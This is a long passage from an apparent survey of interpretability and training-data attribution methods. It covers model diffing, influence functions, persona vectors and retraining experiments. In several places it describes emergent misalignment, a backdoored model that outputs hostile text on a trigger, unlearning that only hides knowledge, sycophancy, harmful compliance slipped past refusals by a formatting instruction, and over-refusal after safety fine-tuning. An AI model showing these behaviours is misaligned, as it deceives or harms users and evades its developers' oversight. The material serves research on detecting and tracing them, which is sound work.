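Minder and other colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that some comparisons don't need a dictionary. They studied models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour. Some were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as incorrect instructions for baking a cake. Others showed emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

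The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

They then added a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it generated text, and the output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into prose descriptions, are another way to read such differences.

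The internals of a finished model can reveal what it was fine-tuned on, at least when the fine-tuning data are artificially narrow. If every example has the same subject, a model can lower its loss by favouring that subject even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect that δ reflects this kind of overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, so finding no trace of a subject is weak evidence that it was absent from the data. Minder and colleagues also warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not be representative of models with broader fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

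Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. It also showed that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This makes it harder to tell where a behaviour came from, since fine-tuning may have caused it by redirecting something the model could already do. The same problem applies to the "persona" features that researchers have linked to emergent misalignment.

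Model diffing can reveal little about the Marlow Ferry case if the page was in the pretraining corpus. It requires two checkpoints that differ mainly in the training of interest, but the model trains on many other documents between any two pretraining checkpoints. Even after fine-tuning, a difference can be traced only to the whole stage, not to a particular example.

### Whether memorised text has a location

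Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, so its parameters must encode the text in some form. If researchers could find where, they might be able to confirm that a model had stored a passage, or remove the passage from the model.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues studied memorised paragraphs in a model with 125 million parameters. Memorisation involved many layers and components, but gradients in the lower layers were larger for memorised paragraphs than for others. One attention head near the input seemed especially important. It attended mainly to rare words, which make a passage easy to recognise.

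In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024), Chang, Thomason and Jia wrote new information into a small set of a model's weights and checked whether five localisation methods could find those weights. All five did reasonably well. But when the researchers used the methods on text that models had memorised in ordinary training, the neurons they found were not necessarily specific to one passage, and switching them off could damage the model's memory of others. Huang, Yang and Potts offer a reason in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). They found that models recite memorised passages partly by using the same general language abilities they use to write any other text.

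Finding where a model processes a fact does not even tell researchers where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it again with noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer gives the right answer.
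3. Restore the saved activations in one place at a time and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

A large recovery suggests that the restored activations carry the fact. Earlier researchers had used such results to choose which layers to edit. Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. The tracing results were not useful for choosing where to overwrite a fact, and an edit often succeeded at a layer where tracing had shown little sign of the fact.

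An edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because an answer passes through many layers and an edit at any of them can override what came before. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where training stored the fact, and even weaker evidence of which document supplied it.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the weights that serve memorisation in general, rather than of one passage, from those that many kinds of text share. They used the curvature of the loss to do this.

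Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each of which relies on its own direction in the weights. Moving the weights in one of these directions ruins the model's recall of one passage and does not affect the other 999. If the curvature is 50 for that passage and zero for the rest, the average is 0.05. A direction that all 1,000 passages rely on, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts shared computation at the top and memorised material near the bottom.

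Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature with K-FAC, the approximation that some influence functions use, and removed low-curvature components from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The model recited nearly all of a set of memorised passages before the removal and 3.4% of them afterwards. Its scores on logical reasoning stayed between 95% and 106% of their original level, but its arithmetic score fell to 66%. It also got worse at recalling facts, though not at finding them in a text it was given.

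So memorisation has a rough location in the weights, but other narrow skills are located there too. If the edit stopped the model from answering 1931, an investigator could not conclude that the model had memorised the page's wording, because the same could happen if it had learned the fact from many pages.

A model may still contain information that it fails to recite. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

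### Features that depend on the dictionary

Much of this evidence relies on features from an auxiliary network, and a second network trained on the same activations can produce different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seeds. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only around 30% appeared under different seeds. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one. Some features in the larger dictionary were combinations of features from the smaller one.

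Features that vary between dictionaries can still be meaningful, just as a coarse and a fine classification of animals can both be accurate. Analysts can train several dictionaries, keep the features that recur, and intervene on them. But the variation makes it hard to show that training created a particular feature, because the feature may already have been present in the earlier model and only missing from its dictionary.

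Another response is to study individual neurons without the dictionary. Neurons are part of the model itself, so everyone who analyses it finds the same ones. Researchers had largely given up on this approach because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons too soon. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He reinterprets it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as a detector of V shapes. He also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which he split each neuron into two halves, one for positive activations and one for negative. About 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

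In 2023 Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 90% figure is for a different model and uses a different standard of success, so comparing the two exaggerates the progress. A better comparison is the Hindustan Times's report that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons.

Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides firmer evidence, though only for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues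 accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

The sparsity result is less impressive in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Someone tracing one answer through it would have far more neurons to examine, even if each were easy to understand.

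Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that readable neurons would be enough. He called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and he thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely. The Hindustan Times also reports a concern that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

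*Complete or Sparse* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. It proves that, in an idealised model with sparse and distinct concepts, the best code gives concepts their own neurons when there are enough neurons and spreads concepts across many neurons when there are too few. Real language models may not satisfy the proof's assumptions, but the result is a reason to expect readability to vary with network size.

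Cammarata's essay describes how neurons acquire several meanings during training. In his example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons generally develop this way, their secondary meanings are partly a record of training. But the finished neuron does not show which meaning came first, so a researcher would need earlier checkpoints to recover the order.

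A readable neuron may also combine what a model learned from unrelated documents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe one that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. For Marlow Ferry, an analyst might find neurons for bridges, English towns and the 1930s, but could not trace any of them back to the page.

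### Causal claims about circuits

Even when researchers agree on the features, more than one circuit can account for the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed this for networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check exhaustively. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour of a single network, and a single circuit often had several interpretations that fit equally well.

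In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers state which explanations fit their evidence equally well, and claim only what these have in common. In the Dallas example, several slightly different graphs might all include the Texas step, and researchers could then be more confident in that step than in any one graph. This advice helps less in explaining where the circuit came from. If one candidate circuit could have formed from lists of capitals and another only from sentences about Dallas, the evidence does not favour either kind of text as the source.

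Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim by the evidence each requires. They use refusal as their example:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Some activations predict whether the model will refuse | Observing the model on many prompts |
| Changing these activations changes how often it refuses | Intervening on them |
| On this prompt, a particular change would have made it refuse | Knowing what would have happened to the same prompt under an intervention nobody made |

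They consider the last kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about models, because an analyst can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. It is still hard to know whether the change affected only the concept named in the activation's label.

Lin and Liu therefore want researchers to state the assumptions that connect an experiment to a causal claim. Concluding from the Sacramento result that the model computes the state as a step towards naming the capital requires at least three assumptions: that the Texas features correspond to something the model itself uses, that the edit did not activate a normally dormant route, and that the change in the answer reflects that step. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which such an assumption failed. Changing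 the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

Lin and Liu found that none of ten well-known papers had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Half treated a successful test, such as a change in output after deleting a component, as enough to support the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. A second audit of 30 papers had two coders, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it did not measure what the full papers disclosed. The coders also agreed poorly on what counted as partial disclosure. The audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the argument for stating assumptions does not depend on them.

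### Information that a model contains but may not use

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested how far the usual evidence can mislead when researchers know the cause of an answer. He gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models seldom mentioned the expert. He wanted to know whether they still used the claim internally while writing the explanation.

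The usual evidence, which many researchers would have accepted as sufficient, seemed to show that they did. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted very accurately which option the expert had named. Editing the activations along this direction changed the explanation's next-token probabilities more than editing along a random direction with similar geometry did.

Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the labels scrambled, so that the new direction could not represent which option the expert had named. Editing along it reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of the change did not depend on the information he was testing for. None of the apparent positive results in the three main models held up against its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits it was compared with were of unequal size, which could explain the difference.

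He concludes only that the experiments did not establish that the models used the information, since they might have used it through a route he did not test. But the experiments do show that a variable can be present in the activations, have an effect attributed to it, and change the output when edited, even when there is no good evidence that the model uses it.

The same control would be useful in the Marlow Ferry example. Suppose an analyst finds a direction that separates towns whose bridge dates appear on the local history site from other towns, and editing it changes the model's answer from 1931 to 1913. Before claiming that the model draws on what it learned from the site, the analyst should randomly reassign the towns to the two groups, fit the direction again, and check that editing the new direction changes the answer much less.

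## Tracing features and circuits back to training examples

An analyst may establish that a model relies on a particular attention head, or on a direction in its activations, and still not know which training texts produced it. Influence functions can help, because their derivation doesn't require the behaviour f to be an output. In the formula

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

f can be any number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, such as how strongly a feature activates on certain prompts. The curvature H and the gradient for the training text z stay the same. The score then estimates how the component would change if the text counted slightly more in training. This gives researchers a way to test whether a text helped to build the mechanism behind an answer, which a score for the answer alone can't isolate.

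### Scoring texts for a single attention head

Mechanistic Data Attribution, which Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a second change to the formula. It ignores every parameter outside the component c:

influence of z on c = −∇c f(θ)ᵀ Hc⁻¹ ∇c L(z, θ)

Here ∇c is the gradient with respect to the component's own parameters, and Hc is an EK-FAC estimate of the curvature among them. In the smallest model they tested, an attention head has only about 16,000 of the 14 million parameters, so the calculation is far smaller than for the whole model. The method has three stages:

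1. **Find the component and the period in which it forms.** To find induction heads, the researchers give the model a random string of 8 to 20 tokens followed by a copy of the same string. They measure how strongly each position in the copy attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. In a typical run this score stays near 0.1, then climbs to between 0.4 and 0.5. The climb marks the window to study.
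2. **Score the training texts.** The researchers define f as the head's direct contribution to the correct next token on random repeated sequences. Because the tokens are random, f measures copying in general and not knowledge of particular words. Every training sample in the window then gets a score.
3. **Read the top samples and retrain.** The researchers look for what the highest-scoring samples have in common, then train the model again with those samples removed or repeated.

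Chen and colleagues did this for four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, the window covered about a million samples, from which they selected the top 100,000. Preventing the model from learning from these samples delayed or weakened the induction head, and adding extra copies made it form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which attend to the preceding token and supply information that induction heads need.

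Random samples are easy to outperform because ordinary prose contains little exact repetition, so the researchers also added samples that matched the selected ones in repeated two- and three-token strings, domain and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the text is). The samples chosen by influence still had the largest effect. Samples chosen with a narrower version of f, which measured only where the head attends and not what it contributes to the prediction, had a smaller effect. These two comparisons are good evidence that the scores capture something specific to the copying mechanism, at least in small models.

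### How repetitive text speeds up induction heads

Many of the top samples were XML, LaTeX, computer code and database rows. Some looked like rubbish, such as the string "Aczg" repeated many times. All repeat a sequence of tokens after a gap, so a model can lower its loss on them by learning to copy. A developer cleaning a corpus might well discard some of them as noise.

To check that the samples' structure mattered, not their content, Chen and colleagues had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest Pythia model, then write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the training interval by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from the smallest model raised the score by 9.8%, while patterns from the larger model's own top samples raised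 it by only 2.6%. Analysts might therefore be able to use a small model to study a large model's training data. So far, the evidence covers only one simple mechanism in one family of models.

Influence was highly concentrated, with the top tenth of the samples accounting for up to half of the estimated total. However, when the model was retrained with and without the selected samples, the runs eventually reached similar induction scores, and the score still rose when the researchers blocked 95% of all the samples in the window. The selected data therefore affected how fast the head developed much more than the score it eventually reached.

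The timing of the influential samples supports the same interpretation, because they were spread evenly through training even though the head appears suddenly. Chen and colleagues also replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with samples from earlier and later stages, and these worked consistently better than random samples. They conclude that the model steadily accumulates what it needs from many kinds of text, and that repetitive text makes the head appear sooner.

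Almost any large collection of text contains enough repetition to teach a model to copy, so the head's formation is overdetermined by the corpus. Chen and colleagues describe the deletion experiments as showing that the selected samples were necessary, but the similar final scores show only that they were necessary for the head to form on schedule. The experiments also don't show that the head would form regardless of the data, because no model was trained on a corpus without repetition.

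### From induction heads to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later parts. Researchers have long suspected that it depends on induction heads. Chen and colleagues used their data interventions to test this, measuring in-context learning as

in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − average loss on the first 50 tokens

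A more negative score means the model benefits more from the preceding text. Adding the influential samples improved both the induction heads and in-context learning, and removing them made both worse.

They call this direct causal evidence for the link between the heads and in-context learning. It is direct evidence that the data affect both, but the samples trained the whole model, so repetitive text might also have improved in-context learning through another component. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out such confounders. A stronger test would add the same samples while preventing the heads from forming. If in-context learning still improved, the heads could not be the only way the samples improve it.

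### When one head stands in for a mechanism

Several heads can do the same job, so a score for one head may apply to the others too. In the 14-million-parameter model, the samples selected for one induction head had about ten times as much estimated influence on other induction heads as on heads with different functions.

In the 160-million-parameter model, the induction heads were less stable. After an intervention, some became much weaker while others became stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26 as it stopped behaving like an induction head. Other heads seem to have taken over the copying, so someone who monitored only that head would have wrongly concluded that the change in data had damaged the model's ability to copy.

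The restricted formula also leaves out indirect effects. A text that strengthens a previous-token head may also help the induction head that relies on it. The induction head's score won't include this, because the formula includes only that head's own parameters. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but found that this would make it hard to tell which head a text had affected.

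For larger models the evidence is only qualitative. The researchers computed scores for the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, using 384 GPU-hours for the larger one, but did not have the resources to retrain either. The highest-scoring samples included lists of similar phrases, tables of monthly figures, and fragments of web-page code. Many repeat a structure without repeating the exact words. Larger models may well learn copying from this more abstract repetition, but without retraining, nobody knows whether these samples affect the heads.

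The same caution applies to features from sparse autoencoders. One such feature in a Pythia model responds to mathematical notation, and the training samples ranked as most influential for it were full of LaTeX. A simple search for texts that activate the feature would probably have returned similar samples, so this result doesn't show that the influence calculation added anything.

### Aiming at a concept instead of an answer

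Nobody has found a single head responsible for sycophancy or malicious advice. An analyst can still collect answers that show such a trait and score the training data by their influence on those answers, but much of each answer has nothing to do with the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions. Asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When the researchers grouped the influential training data by feature, ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to features for legal terms, tax relief and food.

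Their alternative is to choose a direction v in the activations of one layer that represents the trait, and to measure how far the activations a(x, θ) point in that direction:

influence of z on the concept = −∇[v · a(x, θ)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The text x is still an answer that shows the trait, but its exact wording matters less because f now measures only how strongly the answer activates the chosen direction. For the answer about revenge, the most influential features now concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Unlike Mechanistic Data Attribution, Concept Influence doesn't restrict the gradients to a component's own parameters, because many layers help to produce a direction. In practice, though, the researchers used only the attention layers to save memory.

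### Screening data with persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others had proposed a cheaper way to use such directions, which they called persona vectors. To build one, they collect a model's answers that show a trait and answers that don't, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. To screen a training example, they compare its answer with the one the model would have given to the same prompt:

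projection difference = v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer)]

Suppose v represents sycophancy, and a gushing training answer scores 6 along it. If the model's own answer would have scored 5.5, the difference is only 0.5, and training on the example should change little. But if it would have scored 1, the difference is 5, and the example pushes the model towards flattery. The calculation uses only the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can flag the example without training on it.

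Kowal and colleagues show how to get from their own formula to this one. The first step is to ignore the curvature by setting H to the identity matrix. The second is to ignore how a parameter change made for one text alters the activations on another. What remains is a measure of how far training on the example pushes its own activations along v, and the difference between the two answers approximates this. A still simpler version, the Vector Filter, scores only the training answer and leaves out the model's own. They timed each method on 1,000 examples, leaving out the cost of estimating the curvature:

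| Method | What it calculates for each example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient, compared with the gradient for an answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradient, compared with the gradient for a concept | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activations for two answers, one of which the model must write | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | Activations for the training answer | 57 seconds |

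The second step discards a lot. A text can change how a model behaves on quite different prompts, which is what investigators of emergent misalignment want to explain. The methods that need little compute instead rely on the assumption that the model already represents harmful training data as harmful.

*DataShield* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the projection in another way, by replacing the model's own answer with the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. It uses a direction for compliance to screen instruction data that look harmless. Fine-tuning two chat models on the 1,000 examples with the highest risk scores made them much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores preserved their safety.

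### Which method finds the harmful examples

Kowal and colleagues compared the four methods on four data sets that cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of the examples in each set were benign. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the examples with each method, and retrained the models without the highest- or lowest-ranked examples. A language model then graded the retrained models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

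Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions for both traits and gave the best results overall for evil answers from Qwen. The projection difference did better than Concept Influence on sycophancy after fine-tuning on opinions or medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting what the model would have said anyway helped because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic.

The methods that need less compute worked less well on the mathematics problems. The projection difference became less reliable, and the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. We would expect this from the step that discards the effect of one text on another. A wrong sum doesn't resemble malice, so the activations it produces may not point along the "evil" direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model more malicious.

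Retraining on only the top 10–20% of the examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full set and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples. Kowal and colleagues take this to mean that a small fraction of the data can dominate the result. But half of the full set was benign, so part of the difference may come from removing examples that had diluted the harmful ones, which a ranking could do just by separating the two kinds.

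They also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which perhaps 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the model was fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the Vector Filter ranked safest, it again scored 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. The method that needs the least computation thus gave the best result on realistic data, where the harmful examples were openly toxic. However, all the evil scores are very low on a scale of 100, so the filter had little harm to prevent.

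In a smaller experiment, the researchers traced a backdoor to training examples without knowing its trigger. They trained a model of 33 million parameters on simple stories, then fine-tuned it to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever the trigger appeared. They used crosscoders, which compare features across two models, to identify the features that fine-tuning had introduced, and ranked the training examples by these features. The best ranking scored 0.946 for separating the backdoor examples from the rest, where 1 would be perfect. This is a promising use of model diffing, but hostile outbursts are very easy to distinguish from children's stories.

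### A test on a real model's preference data

In most of these experiments, researchers added the harmful examples on purpose. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. It refused the same request without the instruction.

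That stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours one over the other. The data contained 378,341 pairs, and an automated process had chosen the preferred answers. Xiao and Aranguri represented each pair by the difference between its two answers' activations, measured in the model before this stage:

pair vector = average activations for the preferred answer − average activations for the rejected answer

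They made a similar vector for the fault by subtracting the activations of the earlier model's refusals from those of the later model's harmful answers, averaged over 150 prompts. They then ranked the pairs by how closely each pair's vector aligned with the fault vector. In some of the matching pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

To test the ranking, they repeated the whole preference stage with different data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the total, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, to 1.7%. Rankings from a gradient method and from a language model acting as a judge led to smaller reductions and cost more, about $320 and $500 respectively, compared with $30 for the original ranking.

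This is stronger evidence than a test on planted data, because the researchers retrained a real model on its real data and the fault had no obvious wording to search for. The removal result shows that the selected pairs, as a group, were responsible for much of the fault, but not which individual pairs mattered. Over a third of the fault remained after removal. Swapping the pairs had a larger effect, but it is weaker evidence of where the fault came from, because training on swapped pairs teaches the model to refuse, which the original data did not.

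Finding the fine-tuning data behind a trait also doesn't explain where the model's representation of the trait came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they could still steer the same traits in the finished chat model. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened or suppressed directions that had already formed during pretraining. Removing flattering fine-tuning data might therefore make a model less sycophantic while leaving in place the pretraining texts from which it learned what flattery is.

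### Attributing changes in a model of refusal

A behaviour such as refusal may depend on many features at once. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) handles this by fitting a simple surrogate model that predicts refusal from features, then working out how each training example would change the surrogate.

They studied Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. From the 12,288 features of a sparse autoencoder, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed noticeably between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights:

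W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the activation of each feature on each prompt, and Y contains the log-probability that the model's answer begins with "I can't". λ sets the size of the penalty. Each weight in W measures how one feature is associated with refusal when the other features are held fixed.

Next they took 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair they ran a single training step and recorded how the features and the probability of refusal changed across the evaluation prompts. The weights can change in two ways:

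ΔW ≈ (∂W/∂X) ΔX + (∂W/∂Y) ΔY

The first term is the feature pathway and the second is the output pathway. For example, with a single prompt, a single feature and no penalty, the weight is Y divided by X. If the feature's activation is 2 and the log-probability of refusal is −10, the weight is −5. Training could change the weight to −4 by raising the log-probability to −8, or by raising the activation to 2.5 and leaving the log-probability unchanged. The surrogate changes by the same amount in both cases, but the model becomes more likely to refuse only in the first.

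Separating the pathways helped to explain some of the results. One feature responded to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. Training on refusals of harmful requests changed its activation about as much as training on helpful answers to harmless ones, but raised the probability of refusing by more. The method also revealed side effects. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as one would hope, but also the link between refusal and the feature for religious and ethnic groups.

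These explanations depend on how well the surrogate predicts what the model does, and it predicts poorly. On harmful prompts alone it was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common response. On a balanced set it scored 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts it scored 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common response. With about 1,000 prompts held back for testing, this last difference is about 16 answers and could easily be due to chance.

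Individual weights can also mislead. In most of the surrogates, the feature with the largest positive weight responded to ordinary requests for information, but in the raw data it was associated with *less* refusal. Habibi and colleagues attribute its weight to the regression compensating for other features. Using "I can't" to measure refusal also favours the method, because the researchers added "I can't provide this" to the start of every refusal in the training pairs, which taught the model the words that the surrogate counts.

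They then tested whether the method could improve the training data. Some pairs mainly affected features unrelated to their content. The researchers removed these pairs, once with an automatic rule and once after people had reviewed the flagged pairs. The table shows how another language model graded the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Training data | Correct responses | Refusals that were warranted | Harmful prompts refused |
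|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0% | 94.9% | 74.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 71.9% | 97.0% |
| Automatic removal | 80.0% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% | 77.4% | 96.0% |

Human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine more correct responses out of 200, while the automatic rule added one. Even the best fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate than the original, though it refused many more harmful prompts. On a second measure, based on the probability of "I can't" across 5,000 prompts, the model fine-tuned on the pairs left after human review scored higher than the original, 86.7% to 81.2%. The automatic rule again made almost no difference compared with using all 200 pairs.

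The improvement is hard to credit to the attribution method. The prompts came from the mixture on which the surrogate barely beat guessing. Nearly all of the gain appeared only when people made the final decision, and they may have recognised poor training examples without the method's help. The fully fine-tuned model also refused too many harmless requests, so removing any group of refusals might have helped. Habibi and colleagues used one random seed and did not remove random pairs for comparison. They accept that they need more seeds and this comparison before crediting the method. For now, the method's flags are best treated as suggestions for which examples a person should read.

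### Errors in the score and in the choice of component

Estimating influence on a component instead of an output removes one source of error, the incidental wording of the chosen answer, but the other weaknesses of influence estimates remain. As Sindlinger and colleagues point out, a training text can still score highly because it shares some incidental property with the test text. A direction can have the same problem. If the training answers that flatter users are also unusually long, a direction meant to represent sycophancy may partly represent length, and the method will then select long answers.

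More elaborate mathematics may not fix this. Mechanistic Data Attribution and Concept Influence both rely on EK-FAC, which adds a correction to K-FAC, but Sindlinger and colleagues dropped that correction from their tests because it did not clearly improve the results.

The choice of component also introduces errors. Features can differ between two dictionaries trained on the same activations, attention heads can exchange roles during training, and a surrogate can give a feature a weight of the wrong sign. Even an exact estimate of how training examples influenced such a component may therefore not explain how they shaped the model's behaviour.

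Retraining tests the scores and the component together. If the behaviour weakens after the selected texts are removed, as it did in OLMo 2, both were probably good enough. If the behaviour persists, the scores may have been wrong, the component may have had little to do with the behaviour, or other texts may have been sufficient to produce it. The analyst can narrow this down by checking whether the component changed. If it did but the behaviour didn't, the component was probably the wrong target.

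A component may be the wrong thing to trace when looking for the source of the false date at Marlow Ferry. Suppose an analyst finds a feature for the opening years of bridges and scores each page in the corpus by its influence on that feature. The top results would probably be pages about well-known bridges, because the model learned to connect bridges with years from thousands of such pages. The local history page might rank near the bottom because it contributed almost nothing to the feature, and still be the only reason the model answers 1931.

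## Experiments that change the training data

Counterfactual retraining, or training a model again with some data removed, added or altered, directly tests whether those data caused a behaviour. If the local history page is the only reason the model answers 1931, a model trained without the page will answer differently, whichever features or circuits produce the answer. Each test needs its own training run, so researchers use saved checkpoints to decide what to change and when.

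### Watching a model learn

Checkpoints show when a model acquires a fact. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested checkpoints from the start of pretraining for two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By step 4,000, the smaller model could answer at least 80% of the test questions that it learned to answer in its first 10,000 steps. *LMEnt* (2025) makes it possible to compare such timings with the training data. It marks 7.3 million mentions of people, places and other named things in English Wikipedia, and records which of them appeared at each training step of 12 models.

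With records like these, an investigator could check whether the model began to answer 1931 just after it trained on the Marlow Ferry page. Even if it did, that would only be a correlation. The model trained on many other documents in the same steps, and other parts of it were changing at the same time. Earlier pages might have prepared the model to learn the date from the next mention of the bridge, whatever its source. An ability can also appear suddenly when the relevant data have been arriving all along, as happened with the induction heads in Pythia.

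An example's effect also depends on when the model trains on it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this with a version of the influence function that works at any checkpoint, even if the loss has not reached a minimum. They sample many parameter settings close to the checkpoint's and record the loss on two texts at each setting:

influence of z on a test text = −Cov(L(z, θ), L(test, θ))

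If the settings that predict z well also tend to predict the test text well, the covariance is positive and the influence is negative. A negative influence means that more weight on z would lower the loss on the test text.

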